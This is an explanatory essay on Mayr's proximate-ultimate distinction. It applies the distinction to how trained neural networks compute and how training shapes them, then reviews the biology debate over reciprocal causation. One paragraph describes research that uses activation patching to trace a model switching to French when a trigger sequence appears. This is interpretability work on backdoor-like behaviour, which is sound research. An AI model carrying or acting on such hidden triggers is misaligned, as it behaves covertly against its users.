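# Proximate and Ultimate Causes of What Trained Neural Networks Compute

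## How a network is trained and how it computes

An artificial neural network is a mathematical function that contains many adjustable numbers. The models behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude are neural networks, and the largest contain hundreds of billions of these numbers, according to He, Achterberg and colleagues (2024). Engineers write a procedure, called training, that adjusts the numbers step by step until the network does well on some measurable task. They do not set the numbers by hand. In *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of research on how networks work internally, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) observe that people specify how models learn but not what they learn.

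Explaining a trained network means explaining both what its numbers do when it runs and why training produced those numbers. In 1961 the evolutionary biologist Ernst Mayr drew a similar distinction in biology, between proximate causes (how an organism works) and ultimate causes (why it evolved to work that way). Whether this distinction also holds for networks is disputed, and the answer depends on details of how they compute and how they are trained.

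### From input to output

A network consists of artificial neurons in layers, and each neuron holds one number, its activation. Donner, Geary and colleagues (2026), in *Build Your Own Neural Network From Scratch*, give the arithmetic for a simple case:

a_i = ReLU(Σ_j w_ij a_j + b_i)

Here the a_j are activations in the previous layer, w_ij is the weight on the connection from neuron j to neuron i, and b_i is a constant called the bias. ReLU leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. For example, if a neuron receives activations of 0.5 and 2 through weights of 4 and −1, and its bias is 1, the sum is 2 − 2 + 1 = 1, so its activation is 1. With a bias of −1, the sum would be −1 and the activation would be 0.

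A trained network uses the same weights for every input, but it computes new activations each time. The two are easy to confuse, and much of the later argument depends on distinguishing them.

Before training starts, engineers set the network's architecture, which is the number of layers, the number of neurons in each layer, and which neurons connect to which. Most current language models use the transformer architecture, which keeps a separate list of numbers for each position in the text. Each layer reads these lists and adds its output to them. Attention modules mainly carry information from one position to another, while blocks of ordinary neurons often transform the information or retrieve facts. Because the parts add their outputs together, researchers can split the total into contributions from each part.

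Running the network once, from input to output, is a forward pass:

y = f(x; θ)

Let x be the input, y the output, and θ all the weights and biases. From here on, "weights" includes the biases. For a language model, x is a stretch of text cut into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and y is a list of probabilities, one for every token that could come next. To write a sentence, the software picks a token from that list, adds it to the text and runs another forward pass. The text a user supplies at the start is the prompt.

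### One step of training

Training needs a number that measures how far the network's outputs are from the desired ones. This number is the loss, L. Its gradient, ∇L, has one entry per weight, which gives the slope of the loss as that weight alone increases. Gradient descent moves every weight a little way against its slope:

θ(t+1) = θ(t) − η∇L(θ(t))

The letter t counts the steps, and η, the learning rate, sets their size.

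A model with a single weight is enough to show the rule at work. Let f(x; θ) = θx, and let the only training example be x = 2 with a correct output of 6, so that the right weight is 3. Take the squared error as the loss, L = (2θ − 6)², and start from θ = 1. The model outputs 2, the loss is 16, and the gradient is 4(2θ − 6) = −16. With η = 0.1 the update gives

θ = 1 − 0.1 × (−16) = 2.6

The output is now 5.2 and the loss is 0.64. A second step takes θ to 2.92. With η = 0.3, the first step would have overshot, taking θ to 5.8 and the loss to about 31, and further steps would have increased the loss.

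For a large network, an algorithm called backpropagation uses the chain rule of calculus to compute all the entries of the gradient in one backward pass. Each step normally uses a small random batch of examples instead of the whole dataset, and this procedure is called stochastic gradient descent. The starting weights are usually random as well, so two runs with the same architecture and data generally end at different weights. The algorithm that turns gradients into weight changes is called the optimizer. The rule above is the simplest optimizer, and the ones in common use also keep running averages of past gradients.

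In *A Dynamical Systems Perspective on the Analysis of Neural Networks*, Chemnitz, Engel and colleagues (2025) call a forward pass, in which data flows through fixed weights, the dynamics *on* the network. They call training, in which the weights change, the dynamics *of* the network. During training, each process affects the other, because every gradient comes from a forward pass and every forward pass uses the weights from the last update.

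### Pretraining, reinforcement learning and use

The training objective is the quantity that training lowers or raises. A language model usually goes through several stages with different objectives.

Pretraining is the first stage of training and uses most of the training text. The model receives a passage, and the loss is the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the token that came next. If the next token is "Paris" and the model gave it a probability of 0.2, the loss is about 1.61; at 0.8 it would be about 0.22. Developers save copies of the weights, called checkpoints, during training. *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) compares checkpoints of the open model OLMo 2 from early in pretraining (after 5 billion tokens) to the end of its first stage (after 3,896 billion). All of them have the same architecture and number of weights, so any difference in behaviour comes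 from the values of the weights.

Reinforcement learning uses a reward in place of a fixed next word. The model receives a prompt x and produces a response y, and a scoring procedure returns a number r(x, y). Training then shifts the weights so that high-scoring responses become more probable, which means that the model produces the very responses it trains on. Researchers in this setting call the model a policy and write it π(y|x), the probability of response y given prompt x. *Beyond Verifiable Rewards* (2025) gives the usual objective, which training raises:

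E[r(x, y)] − β KL(π, π_ref)

The term E[r(x, y)] is the average reward. KL measures how far the policy's probabilities are from those of a reference model, typically the model at the start of training, and β sets how strongly the objective penalizes that difference.

In a game, the reward can be the score, but good conversation has no score. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes the common solution, in which people compare pairs of outputs, a separate reward model learns to predict their preferences, and the policy trains on the reward model's scores. The developers of the language model Mellum 2 did not need a reward model because, according to the *Mellum2 Technical Report* (2026), every prompt in their reinforcement-learning data had an answer that a program could check.

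These stages can branch. *Represented but misread* (2026) follows OLMo 3, whose developers trained copies of one pretrained model in three ways: one for explicit reasoning, one for conversation, and one with reinforcement learning directly, without first fine-tuning it on example answers. The resulting models share an architecture and pretraining history but have different weights.

Once people are using a model, its weights θ stay fixed unless the developers train it again. Each prompt produces new activations and an output, and a long conversation lengthens the input x without changing θ.

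### Finding a mechanism inside a network

Millière and Buckner (2024), in *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models*, point out that someone could write out a trained network in full, as one enormous composite function, and still have no explanation of its behaviour on a particular sentence. Saying that the model predicts the next token or multiplies matrices only redescribes the behaviour. They ask for a mechanistic explanation, which identifies the parts, what each part does, and how their organisation produces the behaviour.

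Barez and colleagues use "mechanism" in much this sense, to mean the organisation of activations and operations that together produce a given behaviour. Researchers usually describe a mechanism as a circuit. The whole computation can be drawn as a diagram, with a node for each component (such as an attention module) and an arrow wherever one component's output feeds into another. A circuit is the part of that diagram that does a particular job.

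Researchers test what information a network's activations contain by training a probe, a small classifier that reads some property off the activations, such as whether the subject of a sentence is plural. A successful probe shows that the information is present but not that the rest of the network uses it, so probing alone does not reveal the mechanism. Millière and Buckner compare the situation to throwing block letters into a pond. A good enough decoder could recover the word from the ripples, but nobody would conclude that the pond represents the word.

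To test whether the network uses the information, researchers change the activations and observe the output. The crudest method is ablation, which switches a component off. Activation patching is more informative and takes three forward passes, all with the same weights. In Millière and Buckner's illustration, the researcher first runs the model on "The capital of France is", gets "Paris", and stores the activations. The second pass runs "The capital of Germany is" and gets "Berlin". The third repeats the Germany prompt but replaces one component's activations with those stored from the France run. If the output changes to "Paris", that component carries information about the country, and later parts of the network use it.

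A patch can be scored by how much of the difference between the two original runs it recovers. Suppose, for illustration, that the probability of "Paris" is 0.90 in the France run, 0.02 in the Germany run and 0.68 in the patched run. The patch has then recovered (0.68 − 0.02) / (0.90 − 0.02) = 75% of the difference. *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models* (2026) applies the same idea to a model that switches from English to French when a trigger sequence appears in the prompt. The researchers replaced the trigger with noise, which returned the output to English, and then restored the original activations one component at a time to see how much of the French came back.

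A single successful patch is fairly weak evidence for a whole circuit. Barez and colleagues also test whether the circuit is necessary, meaning that the behaviour degrades when researchers remove it, and sufficient, meaning that the behaviour survives when everything outside the circuit receives activations from a corrupted run. Small circuits that pass both tests are rare, and they report that a typical circuit accounts for 60 to 80% of the variance in the behaviour. This is partly because networks have redundant pathways, so when researchers block one, another can do the same work. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) also requires the effect to carry over to examples that weren't used to find the circuit.

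### Two answers to one question

Someone types "The capital of France is" into a language model, and the model continues with "Paris". Why does it do that?

One true answer describes how the weights process the prompt. The word "France" produces activations that carry information about the country, attention modules move that information to the end of the prompt, and the components there raise the probability of "Paris" above that of every other token. The details vary between models, and an analysis may find only one of several routes, but patching can test each step of such an account on the trained network.

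Another true answer describes training. The pretraining text contained many passages that link France with Paris. Whenever the model gave "Paris" too low a probability in such a passage, the gradient pointed towards weights that would give it a higher one, and the update moved θ that way. The most direct test is to take those passages out, train again and see whether the answer changes. For a large model that is very expensive, so researchers estimate the effect from the update rule. If one step trained on a passage m, the loss on the France sentence changed by roughly

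−η ∇L(France) · ∇L(m)

where the dot means multiplying the two gradients entry by entry and adding up the results. A positive product means that the step on m made "Paris" more probable, and m need not contain the sentence or anything close to it. Barez and colleagues show a case in which a model translated a few lines about playing frisbee with a dog into Chinese. A related gradient-based method picked out, as influential training text, English sentences about a pop singer's career with Chinese versions beside them.

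The two answers are compatible. In Mayr's terms, an account of how the weights turn the prompt into "Paris" is a proximate explanation, and an account of why training produced those weights is an ultimate one. It is less clear whether researchers can establish how a network computes without asking why training made it compute that way, and whether knowing the training objective helps them predict its mechanism.

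## Mayr's distinction and the case for keeping it

Mayr set out the distinction in *Science* in November 1961, in an article adapted from a lecture at MIT. He was a zoologist at Harvard and one of the architects of the Modern Synthesis, the mid-century theory of evolution that combined natural selection with genetics. In the article he described biology as two largely separate fields under one name. He wrote that functional biologists ask "How?" and evolutionary biologists ask "Why?". Functional biologists study how the parts of an organism, from molecules up to organs, operate and interact. They mostly do experiments, isolating one component and holding other conditions steady to work out what it does. Evolutionary biologists study how organisms came to have their present characteristics.

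Mayr pointed out that someone who asks "why" may want a history ("how come?") or a purpose ("what for?"), and he thought evolutionary biologists wanted the history. But he still held that a bird starting its migration acts purposefully, because it carries a program for doing so in its DNA, and he compared this with the purposiveness of a programmed computer. Nobody planned the bird's program, which evolved because birds whose programs suited their surroundings left more offspring.

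Mayr also restated the distinction using the idea of a program, meaning the information in the DNA of a fertilized egg. Functional biologists can take the program as given and study how it is decoded, from the growth of the embryo to the daily running of the adult body. Evolutionary biologists have to explain how the species came to have the program, and they study the laws that govern how it changes from generation to generation.

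### The warbler and its four causes

Mayr's example was a warbler at his summer place in New Hampshire, which began its southward migration on the night of 25 August. He asked why it did so and listed four causes, all of which he considered legitimate:

- An ecological cause: the warbler eats insects and would starve if it tried to spend the winter in New Hampshire.
- A genetic cause: in the course of its species' evolution, the warbler acquired a genetic constitution that makes it respond to the right signals from its environment. A screech owl nesting next to it lacks this constitution and stays where it is.
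- An intrinsic physiological cause: the warbler responds to the shortening of the days and is ready to leave once the hours of daylight fall below a certain level.
- An extrinsic physiological cause: a cold air mass with northerly winds passed over the area on 25 August, and the sudden drop in temperature set off a bird that was already prepared to go.

Mayr called the bird's response to day length and the drop in temperature proximate causes. He called the winter shortage of food and the bird's genetic constitution ultimate causes, because they have a history and entered the system through thousands of generations of natural selection. He thought a complete understanding of the migration requires both kinds of cause.

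Starvation next January cannot cause a warbler to leave in August. *Proximate Versus Ultimate Causation and Evo-Devo* (Brown, 2020) avoids this problem by citing the historical lack of food and its effect, through selection, on the genes of ancestral warblers. The bird's genetic constitution, the other ultimate cause, raises a different difficulty, because the DNA is present in the bird on 25 August and helps to run its body. Mayr classed it as an ultimate cause because of how the bird came to have it, but by his own account of functional biology, the decoding of that DNA is proximate. The same DNA can therefore appear in both explanations, depending on whether a biologist is explaining what it does or where it came from.

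### What Mayr used the distinction for

The distinction predates Mayr. In *Proximate and Ultimate Causations* (1993), he traced it back at least a hundred years in biology. He thought the word "ultimate" came from natural theology, where it had meant "caused by God". The biologists John Baker (1938) and David Lack (1954) had already used it to mean evolutionary causes, and Mayr came to prefer the word "evolutionary".

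Mayr's first use for the distinction was to end disputes in which one side described proximate causes and the other ultimate ones. He took an example from the physiologist Jacques Loeb. Earlier writers had explained the growth of a tadpole's legs as an adaptation to life on land. Loeb answered that Gudernatsch could make the legs grow at any time by feeding tadpoles thyroid gland, even the youngest ones, which cannot live on land. Loeb was right about what triggers the growth, but his objection counts only against the view that the need to walk on land triggers it in each tadpole. Frogs could still have evolved a body that grows legs because their ancestors benefited from moving onto land.

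The distinction also had a professional use in 1961. Watson and Crick's discovery of the structure of DNA had set off a boom in molecular biology, which Brown says threatened the central place of evolutionary biology. She reads Mayr's article as an attempt to secure a domain for his own field. *The equally wonderful field*, a history of the period, describes a united front in the 1960s among ecologists, botanists, students of animal behaviour and other biologists who worked mainly in the field or the museum. They opposed what they saw as the molecular biologists' excessive regard for the physical sciences.

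Mayr's distinction gave these biologists a good argument that the success of molecular biology could not make evolutionary biology redundant. If molecular biologists worked out every chemical step by which a warbler responds to shortening days, they would still not have explained why warblers have this response and screech owls do not. The same argument implies that evolutionary explanations cannot replace molecular ones, and Mayr accepted that functional biology needed simplified experiments for its purposes.

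Mayr had been thinking about the distinction before this occasion. Both Brown and later defenders of the distinction use John Beatty's history of Mayr's career, which follows the distinction through Mayr's work as a naturalist, then as a spokesman for evolutionary biology, and later as a historian and philosopher. Brown, citing Beatty, dates Mayr's thinking about it to his doctoral thesis and his studies of bird migration in the late 1920s.

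In 1984 Mayr also used the distinction against Ho and Saunders, two critics of the Modern Synthesis who had suggested that Darwinians ought to explain development, the process by which an egg becomes an adult. In a reply quoted by Scholl and Pigliucci (2014) in *The proximate–ultimate distinction and evolutionary developmental biology*, he wrote that they were unaware of the difference between proximate and ultimate causes. On his account, ultimate causes, "largely natural selection", assemble new genetic programs, and proximate causes decode those programs during development and later life. Mayr therefore counted development as proximate, and Scholl and Pigliucci read him as arguing that this made it irrelevant to evolutionary explanation. Two years later the geneticist Bruce Wallace put the same view more bluntly. He wrote that embryologists need not explain how the development of the body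 affects the evolution of developmental programs, because it does so only through its effect on reproductive success.

This claim is much stronger than anything Mayr needed against the molecular biologists. Two questions can be different even if the answer to one is part of the answer to the other, so the distinction alone doesn't exclude development. According to Scholl and Pigliucci, Mayr also had to assume that development supplies selection with abundant, small and undirected variation.

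Scholars disagree about whether Mayr meant to rule proximate causes out of evolutionary explanations. *Mayr and Tinbergen*, a study of the distinction's place in research on animal behaviour, rejects that reading as implausible. This defence fits the 1961 article fairly well, since Mayr wrote there that the two fields overlap and that a biologist in either one needs to know the other, but it is harder to reconcile with his reply to Ho and Saunders.

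### Readings that critics confuse

People who argue about the distinction do not always mean the same thing by it. Scholl and Pigliucci list four things that Mayr might have been separating: past causes from present ones, evolutionary processes from bodily mechanisms, "why" questions from "how" questions, and one scientific discipline from another. All four readings sort the causes in the warbler case in much the same way, so a reader can move from one to another without noticing, but in other cases they sort the causes differently.

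Mayr did not use "ultimate" to mean "past". Natural selection among the warblers alive today is an ultimate cause even though it is happening now, and the development of an embryo ten generations ago is still a proximate cause, although it came before last winter's selection.

The wording of a question is also an unreliable guide. Scholl and Pigliucci point out that "How did the present mechanisms of bird migration evolve?" is an ultimate question, though it begins with "how". Mayr himself asked *why* the warbler left on 25 August, and one of his answers was a proximate cause, the cold air mass.

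Brown observes that universities often keep ecology and evolutionary biology in one unit and genetics, cell biology and development in others, and she sees Mayr's influence in this. But a physiologist who records which birds survive the winter is studying selection, whatever department they work in.

Scholl and Pigliucci conclude that Mayr was mainly separating kinds of process. In 1961 Mayr contrasted the interaction of an organism's parts with the "forces" that change animal and plant life over time. His 1993 reply to Richard Francis, which defined ultimate causation as whatever is responsible for shaping the genetic program, supports their reading. Francis had proposed replacing "proximate" and "ultimate" with "ontogenetic" (concerning an individual's development) and "phylogenetic" (concerning its ancestry). Mayr objected that the kidney's excretion of urea has a proximate cause but is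 not part of development. Proximate causes therefore include how the finished body works as well as how it grows.

Even on this reading, biologists differ about what counts as ultimate. Haig (2013), in *Proximate and ultimate causes*, argues that the terms have come to conflate two contrasts, the one Mayr emphasized between immediate and historical causes and the one many evolutionary biologists now have in mind between mechanism and adaptive function. He recommends giving up the term "ultimate cause" because it is ambiguous.

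The difference matters for a trait that spread by genetic drift (chance changes in how common a gene is). Such a trait has a history but was not selected for anything, so a biologist can answer "how come?" but not "what for?". Scholl and Pigliucci count drift as an ultimate cause, along with selection and developmental constraints, and leave research to establish which of these mattered in a given case. This seems the better choice, since a definition that included only adaptive functions would exclude the history of a trait that has no adaptive function.

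### The lean version

Scholl and Pigliucci want to keep a "lean version" of the distinction, in which proximate questions are about biological mechanisms and ultimate questions are about the evolutionary processes that produced those mechanisms. This version contains no claim about which causes matter to evolution, so someone can accept it whether they believe development steers evolution strongly, weakly or not at all.

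They explain the difference with contrastive questions, which have the form "why this rather than that?" For the proximate question, they compare a bird that flies south with another bird that is identical except that it lacks the same neural mechanism. If both birds come from one population, the neural mechanism can explain the difference between them, but natural selection cannot, because they share the same history of it. For the ultimate question, they compare birds that fly south with another population that has a different history of natural selection. That difference in history can explain why one population has the mechanism and the other does not.

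Changing the contrast in Mayr's example has the same effect. The warbler left on 25 August rather than on the 24th because the cold air arrived on the 25th. Its genes and its need for winter food were the same on both nights, so neither explains the timing. But if we ask why the warbler left when the owl beside it stayed, the cold air can't be the explanation, because it passed over both birds. A biologist has to cite some difference between the species.

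The comparison with the owl also shows that stating the alternative does not always settle which kind of explanation someone wants. A physiologist could answer that warblers prepare to leave when the days shorten and owls do not, while an evolutionary biologist could answer that selection favoured leaving among the warbler's ancestors and not among the owl's. Both answers address the same contrast, but only the second is ultimate. Scholl and Pigliucci avoid the problem by also specifying the relevant difference, which is a missing neural mechanism in one comparison and a different history of selection in the other. The lean version still holds, but it needs these differences as well as the contrasts.

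They are still enough to settle Loeb's dispute. Thyroid feeding explains why some tadpoles grew legs earlier than others that were not fed thyroid. The advantages of life on land help explain why frogs grow legs in response to thyroid hormone at all.

### Irrelevant causes and background causes

A cause is irrelevant to an outcome if changing it would not have changed the outcome. People sometimes explain an outcome without mentioning causes that did make a difference, a practice Scholl and Pigliucci call explanatory abstraction. They think much of the criticism of Mayr comes from mistaking this practice for a claim that the omitted causes are irrelevant.

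In one of their examples, a shed burns down, and an investigator names the arsonist's match but not the oxygen in the air, although the fire needed both. Oxygen surrounds every shed, so only the match explains why this shed burned rather than another. A court also has a practical reason to focus on the match, because a person struck it. In another example, a doctor can say that a lack of vitamin C causes scurvy without mentioning that the body uses vitamin C to make collagen. The investigator leaves out something that acted alongside the match, and the doctor leaves out a link in the chain from cause to effect, but neither denies that the omitted cause was at work.

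What belongs in the background depends on the case. In an archive that keeps its air low in oxygen to prevent fires, a leak of ordinary air might explain a fire.

Scholl and Pigliucci use this idea to answer an objection by Amundson, a critic of Mayr's view of development. Amundson argued in 2005 that evolution can change an adult's form only by changing the embryological processes that produce it, and that nobody can understand evolution without understanding development. Scholl and Pigliucci reply that this argument proves too much, because biochemical processes also run in every organism and change under selection, so every evolutionary explanation would have to include biochemistry too. They add that Mayr can hardly have overlooked development, which on their interpretation he treated as the doctor treats collagen. He insisted that selection acts on the phenotype, the organism with its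 traits, and not directly on its genes, and an organism has to develop before it has any traits to select.

The reply is a good answer to the demand for complete causal accounts, but it may be too generous as an interpretation of Mayr. If he was only leaving development in the background, then Ho and Saunders disagreed with him about how much development contributes to explaining evolution. They were not confused about kinds of cause, and he could not settle the disagreement by pointing to the distinction.

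Biologists have to look at particular cases to settle whether they can ignore development. Brown describes evolutionary biologists' habit of ignoring it as an empirical "bet" that this will do no harm in most cases, though none of them thinks it is safe in all. Alberch and Gale, whose 1985 work Scholl and Pigliucci discuss, had made a similar point. They wrote that nobody disputed that development links genes to traits, and that researchers had to show how much more they could explain by including it.

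### Compatible answers and independent answers

A biologist who accepts the lean version must hold that proximate and ultimate answers do not compete. Even a complete account of the warbler's response to day length cannot replace an account of how that response evolved, and its success is no reason to doubt the evolutionary account. Opponents of Mayr accept this much. Laland, Sterelny and colleagues want biologists to give up other parts of his view, but in *Cause and Effect in Biology Revisited* (2011) they call the separation of how-answers from why-answers valid and useful. Answers of the same kind can compete. If one physiologist thinks that day length readies the warbler for departure and another thinks that only temperature does, at most one of them is right.

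The lean version does not imply that researchers can find either answer without the other. Brown reports that many biologists treat proximate and ultimate causes as largely autonomous, so that a "how" question can be answered adequately without evolution and a "why" question without mechanisms. This assumption is reasonable for bird migration, but it need not hold in other cases. Laland and colleagues list it among the features that made migration such a convenient example for Mayr.

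When a shed burns down, "Who started the fire?" and "How did the fire spread?" are different questions with compatible answers, but an investigator may still have to reconstruct how the fire spread to find out where it began and whether anyone lit it. Similarly, someone could accept Mayr's distinction for neural networks and still find that, in practice, nobody can identify a network's mechanism without studying its training.

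An ultimate explanation can also be correct without allowing predictions. Mayr argued in 1961 that biologists can use natural selection to explain a great deal but can seldom forecast its results. Breeders and researchers studying selection had repeatedly found that separate lines under the same selection pressure respond at different rates and with different side effects, none of them predictable. Biologists can therefore know what selection favoured without knowing much of what it produced.

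The most disputed addition to the lean version is the idea that ultimate explanations must not mention proximate processes. Laland, Odling-Smee and colleagues (2012), in *More on how and why*, attribute this idea to Mayr as a corollary of his distinction, and they reject it. Scholl and Pigliucci also reject it, but they deny that it follows from the distinction, so they see no need to abandon the distinction. Shan (2024), in *The Debate over Proximate and Ultimate Causation in Biology*, describes a controversy that has continued for more than sixty years, in which some participants want biologists to drop the distinction and others defend it. They disagree partly about whether this idea is part of the distinction.

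## The objection from reciprocal causation

In 2011, fifty years after Mayr's article and in the same journal, Laland and colleagues challenged the idea that ultimate explanations must leave out proximate processes. They accepted that "how" and "why" questions need different answers, but argued that Mayr had described causation as running only from the environment to the organism. In many cases, organisms also change their surroundings during their lives, and the changed surroundings then select among those organisms or their descendants. Laland and colleagues use the term "reciprocal causation" for processes like this, in which A affects B and B later affects A.

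They saw the same disagreement in disputes over embryonic development, human cooperation and culture, among others. In each, some researchers think that feedback makes a process such as learning relevant to evolution, and their opponents reply that these researchers have mistaken a "how" answer for a "why" answer. *Evolutionary theory and the ultimate-proximate distinction in the human behavioral sciences* (Scott-Phillips, Dickins and West, 2011) makes this complaint about parts of the literature on human behaviour.

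### Why bird migration is an easy case

Laland and colleagues think that Mayr chose his example well, because four features of migration keep the two kinds of cause separate. Migration is so demanding that biologists can be fairly sure selection favoured it. Birds descend from flightless dinosaurs, so the earliest birds probably did not migrate, which makes it clear what the trait evolved from. Migration does not affect the seasons. Finally, physiologists can work out how a bird times its departure, and evolutionary biologists can study the advantages of leaving, without needing each other's findings.

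A biologist who explains migration by the lack of food in winter can stop there, because the causes of winter, such as the tilt of the Earth's axis, do not depend on birds.

In an endnote, the same authors doubt that even migration is this simple. Animals can migrate without flying, so the earliest birds may have migrated after all. Some birds also seem to learn part of their migratory behaviour from others.

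### The peacock's tail

A peacock's tail differs from migration because the selection comes from other peafowl. A peahen's inherited tendencies, modified by her experience as she grows up, lead her to prefer some tails to others. She mates with a male whose tail she prefers, so males with such tails father more chicks, and the genes that contributed to those tails become more common. Once the tails have changed, a hen's preference affects her offspring differently, so selection on preferences changes too.

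An explanation of how a peahen chooses a mate, in terms of her senses, brain and upbringing, is proximate. But an explanation of why peacocks have long tails has to cite peahens' choices, because those choices selected for long tails. The same process is therefore part of a proximate explanation of the peahen's behaviour and an ultimate explanation of the peacock's tail.

A defender of Mayr could still argue that causation runs one way, because earlier selection built the hen's preference and her upbringing only links one round of selection to the next. Laland and colleagues (2012) reply that the immediate cause of selection on the tails is the preference a hen actually has, which both her genes and her environment helped to form. If young hens began to have different experiences and came to prefer different tails, different tails would spread, even though no gene for preferences had changed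 beforehand.

The cycle has no obvious starting point either. It could have begun with a preference hens already had, or with differences in tails that were linked to fitness. If hens first acquired the preference through experience, a developmental process set off the evolutionary change. Laland and colleagues give the example of house finches, which adapted quickly as they spread across North America. The birds' responses to conditions during egg formation, along with other effects of mothers on their young, helped populations diverge in how much males and females differ in size.

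### The earthworm's soil

Earthworms produce the same kind of feedback through soil, which is not alive. As they process soil, they change its structure and chemistry. These changes can outlast the worms that made them, and later worms hatch into the altered soil. How well a worm's water-balance organs serve it depends on the soil, so earlier worms alter selection on the organs of later ones. Biologists use the term niche construction for cases where organisms change the environment that then selects among them or their descendants. They call the altered surroundings an ecological inheritance.

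The ultimate explanation of why earthworms process soil is selection in a soil environment. But earlier earthworms are a large part of the reason the soil was like that. This complication does not arise in explaining bird migration, because birds do not cause winter.

Some biologists answer that niche construction is itself a product of selection. Haddad (2024), in *The Scope of Reciprocal Causation*, gives Richard Dawkins's version, in which genes associated with good beaver dams survived at the expense of genes associated with bad ones. The dam is then as much an adaptation as the beaver's tail and can be explained in the same way. This may be right about why beavers build, but it works less well for changes that organisms make by accident or through learning. People who planted crops inadvertently created breeding grounds for mosquitoes, and malaria then selected for genes that protect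 against it. Because farming is learned, selection on farmers' genes before they farmed would not explain why they later faced so much malaria.

### Two causal diagrams

Laland and colleagues draw the disagreement as two causal diagrams. In the one they attribute to Mayr, genes and environment produce an organism's trait, and the trait and environment determine its fitness, meaning how well it survives and reproduces. The genes and fitness of one generation determine the genes of the next. In this diagram, the environment changes independently of the organisms.

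Write T for the trait, G for the genes and E for the environment, with N for the present generation. In this diagram

P(T_N | G_N, E_N, earlier generations) = P(T_N | G_N, E_N)

In words, once we know the present genes and environment, the past adds nothing to a prediction of the trait. The present state screens off the past, which is why a physiologist can ignore evolution. Evolutionary biologists can ignore development for a different reason. A trait in one generation affects the trait in the next by a single route, through fitness:

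T_(N−1) → fitness_(N−1) → G_N → T_N

Their own diagram has more arrows. As an animal develops, its traits change which of its genes are active and also change its surroundings, and both changes feed back into its further development. Some of the effects outlast the animal, which opens routes to later generations that do not pass through the parents' fitness. One of them is

T_(N−1) → E_N → T_N

and the changed environment E_N also affects fitness in generation N.

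Unlike Mayr's diagram, the other one implies that the previous generation's traits help predict the present environment even when we already know the previous generation's environment. To test this with earthworms, a researcher could take plots that started with similar soil and check whether the activity of one generation of worms predicts the soil in which the next one lives. Laland and colleagues point out that statistical methods can distinguish between causal diagrams using observations alone, so biologists needn't always run a randomized experiment.

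Even with the extra arrows, a description of the present still screens off the past, though it has to include more than genes and an outside environment. Suppose a biologist knows a worm's genes, which of them are active, the state of its body and the condition of the soil. To explain how the worm works now, the biologist doesn't need to know whether its ancestors or a gardener loosened the soil. Reciprocal causation therefore bears mainly on whether evolutionary biologists can ignore development, and it gives physiologists little new reason to study evolution.

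Amundson's causal completeness principle makes the more general demand that evolutionary explanations include development. Scholl and Pigliucci reply that the principle would bring in biochemistry as well. Their reply works against a demand for every link in the causal chain, but it has less force in the case of the peacock's tail, where the hens' preferences help to explain why long tails spread rather than short ones. Scholl and Pigliucci themselves recommend contrastive questions of this kind, and a cause that makes the difference belongs in the answer. Biochemistry would belong there too if a biochemical difference had led the hens of one population to choose differently.

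### Whether the critics need the distinction

Dickins and Barton (2013), in *Reciprocal causation and the proximate–ultimate distinction*, object that Laland and his co-authors rely on the distinction they attack. Rama (2024), in *Explanatory Domains and Reciprocal Causation*, quotes the central step of the objection, that two things must be distinct before they can interact. Anyone who holds that proximate and ultimate causes interact has therefore already distinguished them.

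This is a fair point against some of the wording in the 2011 paper, which describes proximate and ultimate factors as interacting, but not against its main claim. Laland and colleagues want to drop the rule that a "why" answer may not mention development, but they never proposed merging the two questions. The rule does not follow from the two causes being distinct. A hen's choice of mate, for example, helps to explain the male's tail even though the choice and the tail are distinct.

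In their 2012 paper, Laland and colleagues raise the further difficulty that biologists may disagree about whether a process is proximate or ultimate even when they think clearly about the terms. Culture is the main example. Evolutionary psychologists often compare cultural influence to the buttons on a jukebox, because they think it switches people between behavioural programs that all come from natural selection. Researchers who study cultural evolution think that people build up knowledge over generations by learning from one another and selectively keeping practices. Laland and colleagues conclude that culture is a proximate mechanism if genes largely determine what people can learn, but that its history offers a second kind of ultimate explanation if biological fitness leaves the design of languages, cars and computers mostly open.

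For example, a study based on family trees of languages concluded that cultural evolution is the main influence on word order, and that a language's present state shapes what it can become. Critics of such explanations, including Scott-Phillips and colleagues, reply that cultural transmission is a proximate mechanism and that an ultimate explanation has to show how a way of speaking affects reproduction. Both sides could agree about how children learn word order and still disagree about whether they had explained *why* the language has it. The lean version can treat cultural history as an ultimate cause only if its defenders count cultural change as an evolutionary process.

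### Feedback in standard models

Dickins and Barton also hold that standard evolutionary theory already accounted for the phenomena that Laland and his co-authors describe. Svensson (2018), in *On Reciprocal Causation in the Evolutionary Process*, agrees that causes which later become effects raise questions about Mayr's distinction, but he doubts that such causes are new to the theory. Biologists have long included feedback in mathematical models of arms races between species, sexual selection, and the way ecological and evolutionary change affect each other. Svensson traces the idea of reciprocal causation to *The Dialectical Biologist*, by Richard Levins and Richard Lewontin, and suggests that it may be one of the few contributions of Marxist philosophy to evolutionary theory.

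Another of Svensson's examples is frequency-dependent selection, in which the success of a variant depends on how common it is. A made-up case shows how such a model works. Suppose that a variant makes up a fraction p of a population, that its carriers leave 1.5 − p offspring each on average, and that everyone else leaves 1. Its fraction in the next generation is

p′ = p(1.5 − p) / [p(1.5 − p) + (1 − p)]

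If the variant starts at 10% of the population, it rises to about 13.5% in one generation. If it starts at 80%, it falls to about 74%. In both cases it moves towards 50%, where the two types leave the same number of offspring. Selection changes the make-up of the population, which in turn determines how selection acts in the next generation.

The equation includes feedback but leaves out development. Laland and colleagues had already made this point in 2012, granting that evolutionary biology is full of feedback but complaining that most analyses omit what happens within a lifetime. The example takes the quantity 1.5 − p as given. If the rare variant does well because predators learn to look for the common one, how quickly they learn would affect that quantity, and a biologist might have to study their learning to explain why the population settled at 50% rather than 30%.

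Svensson's evidence is a good reply to the claim that reciprocal causation is a new discovery and that biology needs a new theory to account for it. It does not support the rule that ultimate explanations must exclude proximate processes. Some of his cases count against that rule, since models of sexual selection explain a male trait partly by what females choose.

Haddad thinks both sides use reciprocal causation, but their explanations differ in timescale and detail. Standard theory mostly concerns long-term changes in gene frequencies in whole populations, and its explanations are coarse enough to apply across species. Its critics start from events within a lifetime and give finer, more local explanations of individuals or lineages. For beavers, a standard account explains how dam-building spread as an adaptation. A niche-construction account explains how a particular dam alters the stream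 and the wetland, how young beavers inherit these surroundings along with their genes, and how the surroundings then affect other beaver traits. Haddad concludes that the two kinds of account can coexist, and that reciprocal causation alone does not justify replacing standard theory.

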